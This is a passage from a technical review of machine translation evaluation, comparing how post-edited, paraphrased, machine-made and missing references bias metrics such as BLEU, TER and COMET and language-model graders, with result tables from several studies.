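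All the systems in the 2016 experiments were statistical or rule-based. In *Machine Translation Human Evaluation* (2018), Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues studied nine neural systems, using data from the 2017 contest of the International Workshop on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT). The systems had translated 603 TED talk sentences from Dutch to German and from Romanian to Italian.

Nine professional translators corrected the outputs while looking at the source. Each translator corrected one output per sentence and an equal number from each system, so that a heavy-handed editor would affect all the systems about equally. With the independent reference, each sentence had ten references. Bentivogli and colleagues computed the error rate in three ways and averaged it over the nine systems.

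| TER computed on | Dutch to German | Romanian to Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reference | 66.10% | 61.56% |
| Targeted reference (HTER) | 29.96% | 31.25% |
| Closest of the nine post-edits | 23.80% | 23.64% |

If HTER is a fair estimate of E, legitimate variation accounts for about half of the error rate on the independent reference. The last row shows that HTER is itself too high. A typical system's own post-edit was the closest reference for about a third of the sentences and tied with another system's for another third. For the remaining third, another system's post-edit was closer. The independent reference was never the closest.

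A correction of another system's output can be closer to a system's output than a correction of its own, because editors change things that were already fine. If one editor rewrites a sentence for style and another makes only the necessary repairs to a similar output, the second version will be closer to both outputs. Pooling the post-edits lowered the error rate by 6.2 points for Dutch to German and 7.6 for Romanian to Italian, so between a fifth and a quarter of the edits that HTER counted were avoidable. Some of this gain may be false, because a careless editor who leaves a mistake in place also produces a very close reference for any other system that made the same mistake.

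Bentivogli and colleagues also scored systems on a single post-edit of another system, and the average scores were much better than those on the independent reference. They concluded that another system's post-edit is a sounder reference than an independent one, whether or not the two systems are similar. The post-edit closest to a system's output did not come from a system of the same laboratory significantly more often than from others, which suggests that the sibling effect in the 2016 table may be weaker among neural systems.

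A lower error rate means less V on average, but a ranking depends on whether V is the same for every system. Averaging over systems hides the advantage of the one whose output the translator corrected. A single post-edit is a good choice only when that system isn't in the comparison, as in the Czech experiment by Bojar and colleagues.

### What the raters' reference does to their ratings

The same dataset bears on the dispute between Fomicheva and Specia and their critics over whether a reference sways human raters. Bilingual linguists gave direct assessment scores in two separate rounds, seeing the source sentence in one and the independent reference in the other. Bentivogli and colleagues correlated each system's sentence ratings with the sentences' error rates, then averaged the correlations over the systems. The table leaves out the correlations' minus signs.

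| TER computed on | Dutch to German, source shown | Dutch to German, reference shown | Romanian to Italian, source shown | Romanian to Italian, reference shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest of nine post-edits | 0.547 | 0.449 | 0.529 | 0.452 |
| Targeted reference | 0.480 | 0.410 | 0.431 | 0.388 |
| Independent reference | 0.192 | 0.358 | 0.214 | 0.357 |

Ratings made from the source agree better with the post-edits, while ratings made from the independent reference agree better with TER computed on that reference. For Dutch to German, the reference-based ratings' correlation with this TER is nearly double that of the source-based ratings. Noise alone would have made the reference-based ratings agree less with everything, so the reference must have shifted the ratings and the metric in the same direction.

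Part of that pull may be legitimate. The references came from TED's open translation project, and if a translator left something out or put it loosely, a rater who trusts the reference will judge the output by a slightly wrong standard, even if the wording itself doesn't mislead them. Wording also affected the raters much less than it affected TER. Even those who saw only the independent reference agreed more with HTER (0.410) than with TER computed against that same reference (0.358).

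Applying the variation discount formula to the two sets of ratings, which cover the same sentences, systems and post-edits, shows how misleading a shared reference can be. With source-based ratings for Dutch to German, TER's correlation is 40% of HTER's, which puts the variance of V at about five times the variance of E. With reference-based ratings, the figure is 87%, which puts the variance of V at less than a third of the variance of E. Graham and colleagues' 2016 experiment also used a shared reference, so it probably understated V too.

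The raters also gave lower scores when they saw a reference. In *Overview of the IWSLT 2017 Evaluation Campaign* (Cettolo, Federico and colleagues, 2017), the 12 Romanian-to-Italian systems average 69.0 with the source shown and 55.3 with the reference shown. For Dutch to German, the averages are 65.7 and 60.9. Ma and colleagues' test could not have detected such a general drop. Cettolo and colleagues suggest that raters with a reference are quicker to penalize missing content, but they call for more research. The systems ranked similarly either way, so showing the reference affected the choice of system much less than the judgment of individual sentences.

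Even the best correlation in the table, 0.547, is modest. As the mistranslated cage bars showed, a serious error may take only a few edits to fix, and a minor one can take many. One system turned a speaker's female friends into male ones. Correcting this required changing a chain of Italian word endings, which gave an error rate of 48%, but the raters gave the sentence 88 out of 100.

### When a pool of post-edits removes the tilt

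A pool of references doesn't favour one system if it includes a post-edit of every system's output. TER uses the closest reference for each sentence, and BLEU gives credit for a word sequence that occurs in any reference. Each system's phrasing can be matched in the pool, so V is small for all of them.

This holds for the four systems from 2016. With all four post-edits as references, BLEU ranks the systems in the same order as the human evaluation, with a correlation of 0.92. The scores are 3 to 4 points above the diagonal scores, so the pool works mainly as a set of targeted references. Adding the independent reference changes little, and the correlation falls to 0.88.

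The picture is very different for a system with no post-edit in the pool. Popović and colleagues left out one post-edit at a time.

| Post-edits in the pool | Statistical 1 | Statistical 2 | Rule-based 1 | Rule-based 2 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 44.9 | 39.4 | 50.0 | 45.1 | 0.92 |
| Without Statistical 1 | 34.8 | 38.1 | 49.5 | 44.4 | 0.93 |
| Without Statistical 2 | 43.8 | 31.1 | 49.5 | 44.5 | 0.98 |
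| Without Rule-based 1 | 44.3 | 38.9 | 35.6 | 43.9 | 0.20 |
| Without Rule-based 2 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 48.9 | 32.2 | 0.19 |

Whichever system lacks a post-edit comes last, even if it is the best of the four. It loses between 8 and 14 points compared with the full pool, while the others lose almost nothing.

Popović and colleagues take the 0.98 correlation, obtained without the worst system's post-edit, as a reason to keep the post-edits of poor systems out of the pool. But removing that post-edit lowers the worst system's score, which improves the correlation because the system belongs in last place anyway. Leaving out the post-edit of Statistical 1 also gives a high correlation, 0.93, although it puts the two statistical systems in the wrong order.

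A larger pool of post-edits reduces the penalty. Bentivogli and colleagues found that post-edits of other systems could bring the average error rate down to the level of a targeted reference, but this took seven post-edits for Dutch to German and six for Romanian to Italian. With nine post-edits in the pool, a system's own is closer than all the others for only a third of its sentences. For Dutch to German, leaving out the system's own post-edit could raise the error rate by at most about 6 points, the difference between HTER and the error rate against the full pool.

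The 2017 contest provides a direct test, because only nine of the 12 systems in each language pair had their output post-edited. Cettolo and colleagues scored the other three on the same pool and warned that this might penalize them. Two of the three came from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), one trained on a small dataset and one on a large one, and the third came from the company GTCT. The table compares their ranks on that pool, out of 12, with their ranks by the source-based human ratings.

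| System without a post-edit | Language pair | Rank by human ratings | Rank by pooled error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIT, large data | Dutch to German | 1 | 1 |
| KIT, small data | Dutch to German | 4 | 5 |
| GTCT | Dutch to German | 6 | 9 |
| KIT, large data | Romanian to Italian | 5 | 4 |
| KIT, small data | Romanian to Italian | 2 | 7 |
| GTCT | Romanian to Italian | 8 | 10 |

Scoring against the pool ranked four of these six entries lower than the raters did, and one higher. A straight line fitted to the nine post-edited systems in each language pair predicts error rate from rating. The six entries without a post-edit have error rates 1.5 points above the line on average, which is consistent with a penalty. But one post-edited system is more than 4 points off its line and others are 2 or 3 points off, so six entries are too few to establish the size of the penalty or rule out that it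 is zero. Any penalty was too small to keep KIT's best Dutch-to-German system from first place.

Adding independent references can also change a ranking. Popović and colleagues had 20 technical sentences with 12 human translations each. One system beat another by 32.1 to 29.4 BLEU points on average when they used one reference at a time, but lost by 62.8 to 64.0 when they used all 12. They found that scores stopped depending on the choice of references only with more than ten references, and that good systems were the most likely to be disadvantaged by a single reference.

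But more references don't always help. Zouhar and Bojar had laypeople improve four sets of human references, and averaged each metric's score over the references instead of using only the closest one. Kendall's tau with human ratings, averaged over six metrics, fell from 0.177 with the four improved sets to 0.174 when they added the originals. The originals mostly repeated the wording of the improved versions and reintroduced the faults.

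### Why editors matter as much as systems

Pooling also evens out differences between editors. Cettolo, Niehues and colleagues (2016), in *The IWSLT 2016 Evaluation Campaign*, had four translators correct English-to-German output from four systems, mixed so that each translator got text of nearly the same quality. TER against the independent reference was between 53.3% and 54.2% for all four batches, but one translator's edits came to 10.7% of the words and another's to 42.2%.

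If each system had a different editor, differences like that would outweigh the differences between systems. Mixing the assignments spreads them across the systems, but each sentence still has a lenient or a strict editor. The pool lets a lighter edit replace a strict editor's version wherever the systems produced similar output. The pool is also biased, since the closest version will often come from whoever edited least, but this affects all the systems alike.

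The choice of reference can affect the ranking. On targeted references, the system that had won the previous year's contest came first, with an HTER of 21.1%. On the pool of five post-edits it came third, with 15.0% against 13.3% for the University of Edinburgh's system. The pooled ranking of the five systems had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the targeted ranking and only 0.20 with the ranking from the independent reference. In English to French, where the gaps between some systems were larger, the pooled and targeted rankings were identical.

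### Two speech translation systems

Few evaluations have the budget for nine translators. The smallest design in which every system has its own post-edit uses two systems. Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues (2021) built such a set in *Cascade versus Direct Speech Translation*, using MuST-C, a collection of translated TED talks. A cascade system transcribes the English speech and then translates the transcript, whereas a direct system translates the audio in one step. Two professional translators per language each corrected 550 segments, half from each system, while listening to the audio.

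| Target language | System | HTER | TER, closest of three references | BLEU, independent reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Cascade | 28.65 | 24.41 | 28.96 |
| German | Direct | 30.22 | 25.60 | 28.46 |
| Spanish | Cascade | 29.96 | 25.30 | 34.05 |
| Spanish | Direct | 28.19 | 24.02 | 32.17 |
| Italian | Cascade | 25.69 | 23.29 | 30.04 |
| Italian | Direct | 26.14 | 23.26 | 28.81 |

The three references are the two post-edits and the independent translation. In Spanish, the direct system scores better on HTER and against the closest reference, while the cascade scores better on BLEU. All three differences are statistically significant. The translators corrected both systems' output, so neither result can come from a bias towards a single corrected system. The most likely explanation is that the independent translator's phrasing happened to be closer to the cascade's.

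Other evidence supports the post-edits, but not conclusively. Linguists who compared the Spanish output with the audio found 190 errors from misinterpreted audio in the cascade's translations and 148 in the direct system's. They may have missed some of the direct system's errors, which are harder to trace because it produces no transcript. Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues, in *Extending the MuST-C Corpus for a Comparative Evaluation of Speech Translation Technology*, counted 6.7% fewer edits for the direct system in Spanish, spread over word choice, word endings and word order, but this count comes from the same post-edits. Overall, Bentivogli and colleagues concluded that people could not tell the two kinds of system apart and did not prefer either.

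Using a single system's post-edit would distort the comparison most when systems are this close. The HTER gaps are between 0.5 and 1.8 points, so almost any amount of V would outweigh them, and the model predicts that whichever system the translators had corrected would score better in all three languages. This is easy to check because FBK, the Italian research institute behind the set, has released both systems' outputs and both post-edits for every segment. The same data would show whether a trained metric such as COMET also scores the corrected system higher.

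## Whether neural metrics depend less on the reference's wording

Three experiments test how far neural metrics depend on the reference's wording, though less directly than FBK's data could. Each experiment keeps the machine outputs and human ratings the same and changes only the reference, so any change in a metric's agreement with the raters must come from the reference.

### Error-free machine output as the reference

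Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023), in *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References*, tested how metrics behave when the reference is a machine translation. Post-editing adds cost and noise, so they looked for machine translations that needed no correction, keeping outputs from WMT's 2021 news contest in which annotators had marked no errors. For example, one English source reads "Face masks are mandatory across the state of California, even in fresh air." The human translator ended the German sentence with "auch im Freien" (also outdoors), while the machine translation has "auch an der frischen Luft" (also in the fresh air), which is closer to the English.

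When they compared systems A and B, they took each sentence's reference from another system, so neither was scored against its own output. They then measured pairwise accuracy, the percentage of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as the human annotators. Guessing would give about 50%. The table shows averages over English to German, English to Russian and Chinese to English.

| Metric | Trained on human ratings? | News, human reference | News, machine reference | TED talks, human reference | TED talks, machine reference |
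|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | No | 73.8 | 64.7 | 71.4 | 53.2 |
| chrF | No | 74.1 | 61.4 | 70.9 | 55.6 |
| Prism | No | 77.0 | 64.0 | 73.2 | 53.3 |
| Fine-tuned Prism | Yes | 77.1 | 67.9 | 70.3 | 61.1 |
| COMET | Yes | 69.3 | 68.5 | 76.8 | 68.0 |

The three untrained metrics lose 9 to 13 points on news and 15 to 20 on TED talks, where they end up little better than guessing. COMET loses 0.8 points on news and 8.8 on TED talks.

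COMET's average accuracy on news held steady, but it was already the lowest of the five metrics with human references. That average also combines a gain of 5 points for English to German with a loss of 5 for Chinese to English. On the English-to-German TED talks, COMET's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 53.8%. The percentages imply that this test had only 78 system pairs, so each pair accounts for 1.3 points, but a fall of 31 points is too large to dismiss as noise.

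On single segments, agreement is steadier for trained metrics than for untrained ones. On news, Kendall's tau falls from 0.283 to 0.274 for COMET, which is trained, and from 0.157 to 0.126 for chrF, which is not. On TED talks, the two trained metrics lose 5% and 7% of their correlation, while the untrained ones lose between 20% and 33%.

### What the Prism comparison isolates

COMET and BLEU differ in almost every respect, so comparing them can't show which difference protects COMET. Prism allows a cleaner test. It is a translation model covering 39 languages that can also "translate" from German into German, which amounts to paraphrasing. Its score for a text y given a text x, S(y|x), is the average log-probability that the model assigns to each word piece of y. The metric applies this in both directions:

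Prism = ½ S(output | reference) + ½ S(reference | output)

The original Prism had learned only from translated texts. Vamvas and colleagues then fine-tuned it on about 280,000 pairs of translations of the same sentence, in which one annotator had rated one translation higher than the other. The main training objective was a ranking loss:

loss = max(0, 0.1 − S(better | reference) + S(worse | reference))

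The loss is zero when the better translation scores at least 0.1 higher than the worse one. Otherwise, training raises the better translation's score and lowers the worse one's. A matching loss covers the reverse direction, from output to reference.

With human references on news, the two versions rank systems with almost equal accuracy (77.0% and 77.1%). With machine references, the original loses 13 points and the fine-tuned version loses 9. On TED talks, they lose 20 and 9 points. Both versions have the same architecture and receive the same two texts, so the difference must come from the fine-tuning. Neither receives the source, so checking the output against it can't explain why the fine-tuned version is more robust.

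A likely explanation is that both translations in a training pair share one reference, so distance from it helps the model rank them only when that distance reflects what the annotator disliked. In the equation D = E + wV, fine-tuning would then lower w, the weight on legitimate variation. But the effect is uneven. For English to Russian, which was not in the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned and original versions are about equal on news with machine references (61.5% and 62.6%).

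### Why the effect runs the other way

Targeted references raised agreement with human ratings in the experiments by Snover and colleagues and by Graham and colleagues, but machine references lowered it here. A targeted reference is edited from the output being scored, which removes most of V. A machine reference is an error-free output from a different system, so it has that system's wording and V remains. It also contains no editor's judgement of the output being scored.

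The remaining V may also be related to quality. Vamvas and colleagues note that the machine references tend to be more literal than the human ones. A system that follows the source word by word will therefore match the machine references more often than one that restructures sentences as a good translator would. V then rises with quality, so Cov(V,Q) counteracts Cov(E,Q) in the formula for the correlation.

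Post-edits of other systems' output did help BLEU in the Czech experiment by Bojar and colleagues. Systems then made many more real errors, so variation in E probably outweighed the bias toward literal wording. The 2021 systems were better and closer in quality, so the bias could more easily determine their ranking.

Vamvas and colleagues concluded that post-edited references probably make metrics less accurate and should be avoided. This advice is reasonable when several systems share a reference, but it doesn't apply when each output has its own post-edit. They also didn't test the translation agency's case, in which one of the competing systems supplied the reference. The bias toward that system would add to the losses in the table.

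### Human references after further editing

Zouhar and Bojar started from human translations instead of machine output, so a system could not gain from having its own output corrected. They used 160 English news segments, translations by 13 systems, and four sets of Czech references. Two sets came from ordinary vendors, one from a better vendor, and one from translation scholars. Zouhar and Bojar put the cost of the better vendor's set at twice that of an ordinary vendor's, and the cost of the scholars' set at three times.

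*Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (Zouhar, Kloudová and colleagues, 2023) describes the editing. Eleven native Czech speakers (four professionals, three students and four laypeople) saw all four translations side by side, graded each one, and then edited it until they would have given it full marks.

The table shows Kendall's tau with human ratings for single segments. The last column is the gain when professionals edited the weakest set.

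| Metric | Weakest vendor | Second vendor | Better vendor | Scholars | Gain from editing the weakest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.082 | 0.103 | 0.109 | 0.103 | +0.035 |
| chrF | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.128 | 0.123 | +0.040 |
| TER | 0.082 | 0.092 | 0.114 | 0.105 | +0.023 |
| BLEURT | 0.159 | 0.156 | 0.199 | 0.178 | +0.027 |
| COMET (2020) | 0.172 | 0.176 | 0.185 | 0.181 | +0.016 |
| COMET (2022) | 0.189 | 0.195 | 0.191 | 0.192 | +0.008 |

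The better vendor's references work best on average, although they cost less than the scholars'. How much the choice matters depends on the metric. BLEU's correlation is a third higher with its best set than with its worst, while the correlation for the 2022 version of COMET varies by only 3%. For BLEURT, a trained neural metric that compares the output only with the reference, it varies by 28%, nearly as much as for BLEU. Training a metric on human ratings therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be insensitive to the reference.

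All the correlations are low. The best metric has a tau of 0.19, which means it orders only about 60 of every 100 pairs correctly, even though the test keeps only pairs with clearly different ratings.

Raw scores moved in the opposite direction from the correlations. When professionals edited the weakest set, the 2020 COMET's average score fell from 65.5 to 60.4, but its tau rose by 0.016. Zouhar and Bojar suggest that the editors may have moved further from the source's structure, or made justified corrections that reduced overlap with the machine outputs.

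Another of Zouhar and Bojar's examples shows that COMET can still react to trivial differences. They scored one Czech translation of a headline about Disney and Sony's third Spider-Man film against 17 references, and the 2020 COMET's scores ranged from −42 to 121. They blame much of this range on translators who dropped the verb "collaborate", which changes the meaning. But two of the references differ only in whether they hyphenate the hero's name, and the scores COMET gave using them differ by 9 points.

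According to *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations*, one of the vendor sets was itself post-edited machine translation. Some system may therefore have had an advantage on that set from the start, and some of the gain from editing may have come from removing that advantage.

### Paraphrased references

Translations often keep the word order and sentence structure of the source, a trait known as translationese. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, suspected that references with this trait give higher scores to machine translations that share it. They asked linguists to paraphrase WMT's 2019 English-to-German references. In a trial on 100 sentences the linguists changed little, so the final instructions were to change as much as possible without altering the meaning, by using synonyms and a different starting point and structure.

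The original reference for the source "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle" follows it clause by clause. A paraphrase reverses the order and says that the problems in Harlem's churches cause the bells to fall silent.

Raters gave the paraphrases 81.8 out of 100 for adequacy, against 85.3 for the originals, although Freitag and colleagues suspect that restructured sentences are harder to rate. The paraphrases were still better references, raising Kendall's tau between BLEU and the human ranking of all 22 systems from 0.72 to 0.79. This means that BLEU ordered about 8 more of the 231 system pairs correctly.

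The improvement is easiest to see among the seven best systems:

| System | Human score | BLEU, original reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.347 | 43.6 | 15.1 |
| Microsoft, first system | 0.311 | 44.8 | 14.9 |
| Microsoft, second system | 0.296 | 44.8 | 14.9 |
| MSRA | 0.214 | 46.0 | 14.2 |
| UCAM | 0.213 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| NEU | 0.208 | 44.6 | 14.0 |
| MLLP | 0.189 | 42.4 | 13.3 |

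With the original reference, BLEU ranked Facebook's system sixth of the seven and put the system that human judges ranked fourth in first place. With the paraphrase, BLEU never contradicted the human order, though it tied two pairs of systems.

The word sequences that matched explain why. Against the original references, the most frequent four-token match in Facebook's output was the German for ", he said.", which occurred 28 times. Against the paraphrases, the most frequent matches were phrases such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" and "7.5 magnitude earthquake", which occurred three times each. A system gets the first kind of match by keeping the source's structure and the second by getting the content right.

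Freitag and colleagues also compared three versions of a system that raters scored 84.5, 86.1 and 87.8. Two of them used extra German text to make the output sound more natural. With the original references, the lowest-rated version had the highest BLEU (39.4, against 34.6 and 37.9). With the paraphrased references, BLEU ranked the three in the same order as the raters, but the scores of 12.5, 12.7 and 12.9 are so close that this may be partly luck. Developers who relied on references like the original ones may have discarded methods that improved their systems.

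Metrics that compare embeddings benefited too. BERTScore's tau rose from 0.78 to 0.82, and the tau of YiSi-1, a similar metric, rose from 0.78 to 0.84. In data from 2018, BERTScore rose from 0.80 to 0.90 and YiSi-1 from 0.82 to 0.91. The wording of the reference still affected these metrics' rankings, even though they were designed to depend less on wording. BERTScore's large gain with edited clinical notes also suggests this. TER was the exception, with a tau of 0.71 for both references.

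Freitag and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Zouhar and Bojar, where the scholars' restructured references worked slightly worse than the better vendor's, but the two experiments measured different things. For single segments, the extra V from a restructured reference acts as noise. Averaging over 1,997 sentences removes most of that noise but leaves any steady advantage for literal systems, which paraphrasing reduces. A reference can therefore be worse for judging sentences but better for ranking systems.

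### A high score and a trustworthy score

BLEU scores around 15 ranked Freitag and colleagues' systems more accurately than scores around 44, even though a BLEU of 15 would normally suggest a very poor system and 44 a good one. The level of a score depends heavily on the average amount of V, while the ranking depends on how V differs between systems. Paraphrasing raises V for all systems and makes it more even across them.

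A metric's average score and its agreement with raters can also rise together. Targeted references raised both for BLEU because they removed V instead of evening it out. A change in the average score after changing the references therefore doesn't show whether the metric has become more reliable, and BLEU scores computed with different references can't be compared.

### How much trained metrics use the source

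A trained metric that also uses the source could be less affected by a misleading reference. Gain and colleagues tested how far this holds for three such metrics. They scored each of 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions three times: with the correct source and reference, with a source from an unrelated example, and with a reference from an unrelated example.

| Metric | Correct inputs | Wrong source | Wrong reference | Effect of wrong reference ÷ effect of wrong source |
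|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 | 10.4 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 | 1.5 |
| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 3.23 | 12.47 | 15.59 | 1.3 |

COMET's scores barely change when the translation has nothing to do with its source. Scores from xCOMET, a successor that also marks errors, and MetricX, Google's trained metric, change a lot when either the source or the reference is changed. MetricX depends more on the reference than on the source for translations into English (a ratio of 1.7) and about equally on both for translations out of English (0.99). It may rely more on whichever text is in English, but Gain and colleagues note that their data can't rule out other explanations.

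These ratios don't measure w because an unrelated reference differs in meaning as well as wording, so even a metric that ignored wording would react to it. The ratios are more relevant to the errors that post-editors miss. Those errors can favor the system whose output was corrected, even when a metric ignores wording. Checking the source could expose them, but COMET gives the source too little weight to help much.

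### Language models as graders

Large language models, which researchers increasingly use to grade text directly, often rely on the reference even when they also receive the source. Gain and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Huang and others in which GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked translation systems with an accuracy of 0.891 when it had only the reference, and 0.876 when it had the source as well. Comparing texts in one language was evidently easier for the model than comparing them across languages. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models.

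More recent evidence comes from outside translation. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a language model that looked for errors in summaries. The model scored 0.552 when given a reference summary instead of the original article, no better than the 0.565 it scored with neither. The reference led the model to mark correct sentences as errors, presumably because a good summary can include facts that the reference leaves out. When the model had both the article and the reference, it appeared to rely mainly on the reference.

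The result was the opposite for questions with a single correct answer. A model given the reference answer reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) of 0.919, compared with 0.852 when given the relevant background text and 0.645 when given neither. Part of this advantage arises because a correct answer repeats the reference. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* concludes that a reference helps when it fixes the one acceptable answer and harms when it is one of many acceptable outputs. Translations and clinical notes have many acceptable outputs, so a language model grading them against a reference may, like BLEU, penalize acceptable outputs that differ from it, in content as well as wording.

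However, evaluators sometimes want a grader to follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), which studies graders of factual answers, defines an ideal grader as one that marks answers by the reference it receives, and counts it as a failure when the model departs from that reference because of its own knowledge. For translation, Gain and colleagues want the source to overrule the reference. Both positions make sense for their tasks, so an instruction to "use the reference" needs to specify what the grader should do when the reference conflicts with other evidence.

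### When the metric has shaped the output

A post-edited reference favors the system whose output was edited, because the reference contains some of that system's choices. A similar problem arises when a system's output contains some of the metric's choices. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, call this metric interference. One common cause is minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which a system generates many candidate translations and a metric picks the one that agrees best with the others. Pombal and colleagues did this with 20 candidates per sentence, translating from English to Chinese.

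| Metric that picked the translation | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |

Every metric gives its highest score to the translations chosen with it. Choosing translations with COMET raises their COMET score by more than a point and lowers their chrF score by 3.5. The fall in chrF could mean that the translations got worse or only that their wording moved away from the reference, and automatic scores can't show which. MetricX also improves, but that isn't independent confirmation, because neural metrics learn from similar data and can share faults. Pombal and colleagues found the same kind of distortion when they compared COMET with human scores.

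Language-model graders behaved similarly. When Prometheus 2 picked the Chinese-to-English translations, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

To correct a compromised metric's scores, Pombal and colleagues train a model to predict them from several other metrics, using only systems that the compromised metric didn't influence, and then use the predictions in place of the real scores. On WMT's 2024 data, the predicted scores ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics did for most language pairs.

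Kocmi and colleagues (2025) warned that WMT25's preliminary automatic ranking might favor systems that use such methods. In the final results, COMET's 2022 version scored 0.709 for system-level agreement with human raters, well behind chrF at 0.789. When Lavie and colleagues left out the translation systems that had been optimized for metrics, COMET rose to 0.770 and chrF barely changed, at 0.786. Most of the gap came from a few systems rather than a general weakness of COMET.

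In the WMT25 results for single segments, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore took the top three places, ahead of the trained metrics. Lavie and colleagues mention the deliberately difficult sources, longer segments and wider range of languages as possible reasons, but find the result surprising and say it needs more analysis. The robustness Vamvas and colleagues found in trained metrics evidently doesn't make them the best choice for every test set.

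### Scoring without a reference

A metric that compares the output only with the source can't give a system a higher score for resembling the reference. Its main drawback is lower accuracy. WMT25 included several graders in versions with and without a reference. In the table, higher numbers mean better agreement with human raters on how to rank systems or translations of the same segment.

| Grader | Systems, with reference | Systems, without | Segments, with reference | Segments, without |
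|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER (language model) | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.549 | 0.499 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.727 | 0.681 | 0.539 | 0.524 |
| COMET and its reference-free sibling COMETKiwi | 0.709 | 0.526 | 0.539 | 0.484 |

The reference helped every time, although removing it only slightly worsened TASER's ranking of systems. COMETKiwi did worse than a control metric that received only the output and scored 0.572 for systems and 0.494 for segments.

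The gap isn't always that large. In Zouhar and Bojar's Czech data, the reference-free version of the 2020 COMET had a tau of 0.171, almost the same as the 0.172 COMET reached with the weakest references and higher than BLEU, chrF or TER reached with any of the four reference sets. An evaluator who has only weak references may gain very little from using them.

Reference-free metrics also make mistakes that a reference would expose. *In the Blind* describes an attempt to build references for WMT's 2026 contest, where ten language pairs had none. Seven models translated the documents under various prompts, producing 26 versions, and reference-free metrics chose one version for each document. A check flagged 154 of the 3,277 chosen texts as being in the wrong language, nine of them wrongly. Of the 198 English-to-Kazakh documents, 51 were in Russian because the metrics had ranked fluent Russian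 above Kazakh. Adding a penalty for the wrong language removed the problem.

The metrics were also poor at choosing between good translations. Judged against WMT25's human ratings, the three metrics that *In the Blind* tested picked the better of two translations of a segment only 56% to 58% of the time. The resulting references scored within two points of the strongest contest systems on the 100-point ESA scale when the selection had kept a frontier model's translation, but 14 to 17 points below them when it had kept a specialized open model's translation.

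These machine-made references still worked well for ranking systems. The chrF ranking of 30 systems had a tau of 0.83 with the human ranking, compared with 0.82 when chrF used human references for the same segments. Despite this high overall correlation, GPT-5.5, which had supplied 23% of the references, got the highest chrF score on the full set while placing eighth with human raters. Popović and colleagues found the same bias in 2016. *In the Blind* did not test whether a neural metric would give GPT-5.5 the same advantage.

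With newer language models, grading without a reference sacrifices less accuracy. *Hy-MT3* (2026) describes TransRubric, a grading method that uses Gemini 3.6 Flash and was given no reference in this test. On WMT26's data it scored 0.920 for ranking systems, close to the best entry's 0.924, and all the graders based on language models clearly beat chrF, COMET and xCOMET. However, both *In the Blind* and Pombal and colleagues cite evidence that language models overrate text from their own model family, so a translation can still gain an advantage from resembling the grader's own output.

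## Test sets whose references were post-edited

The organisers could easily trace why GPT-5.5 came first on chrF in 2026 because they had recorded which model wrote each reference. Organisers usually have no such record because they buy finished translations from an agency.

In 2020, WMT told its agencies to translate from scratch and warned them that it could detect post-edited translations and would reject them. One agency still post-edited the output of a competing system, and the organisers missed it. Kloudová, Bojar and Popel (2021), in *Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation*, discovered this by comparing texts, and the agency then admitted it.

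### A competitor's wording in the official reference

The test set consisted of 130 English news stories, or 1,418 segments, for translation into Czech. Twelve machine systems took part, eight entered by participants and four that were online services listed under code names. CUNI-DocTransformer, from Charles University in Prague, got the highest human ratings of any machine system. ONLINE-B was the best of the online services, but its ratings were noticeably lower. Popel had built the Charles University system, so he and his colleagues had a stake in the comparison. They hired two professional translators to retranslate the whole test set.

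| Text scored | Human rating (DA) | BLEU, official reference | BLEU, first new translation | BLEU, second new translation | BLEU, both new translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official reference | 85.6 | – | 28.91 | 24.18 | 37.22 |
| CUNI-DocTransformer | 82.8 | 35.88 | 36.50 | 30.17 | 47.59 |
| ONLINE-B | 70.5 | 41.11 | 31.08 | 26.39 | 41.00 |

ONLINE-B leads by 5.2 BLEU points on the official reference, but trails by 5.4 on the first new translation and by 3.8 on the second. Changing the reference moves the gap between the two systems by 9 to 11 points. BLEU ranked them in the wrong order on the official reference even though raters scored them 12 points apart on a 100-point scale.

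The last column shows a different problem, which is that BLEU can fall when a translation improves. The official reference is largely ONLINE-B's output, edited by a professional. Kloudová and colleagues had 18 annotators rate both texts from 0 to 10, and the average rose from 5.62 for the raw output to 8.17 for the edited version. But BLEU against the two new translations fell from 41.00 to 37.22.

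Kloudová and colleagues suggest that the translator may have reworded acceptable passages to hide the post-editing, or may have replaced the machine's literal phrasing with freer Czech while the new translators often chose the same literal phrasing. Either way, the editing removed real errors (E) but added legitimate variation (V), and the variation lowered BLEU more than the corrections raised it.

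### Two ways to recognise a post-edit

The first detection formula needs only the output of another machine system. For each document, it compares how well two systems score against the suspicious reference:

Detection 1 = BLEU(ONLINE-B against the official reference) − BLEU(CUNI-DocTransformer against the official reference)

Kloudová and colleagues chose CUNI-DocTransformer because it was the best system and, as far as they knew, was not online when the agency did its work, so the translator could not have used it. A better system should usually be closer to a reference that was not post-edited, which would make the difference negative. It was positive for 104 of the 130 documents, or 80%.

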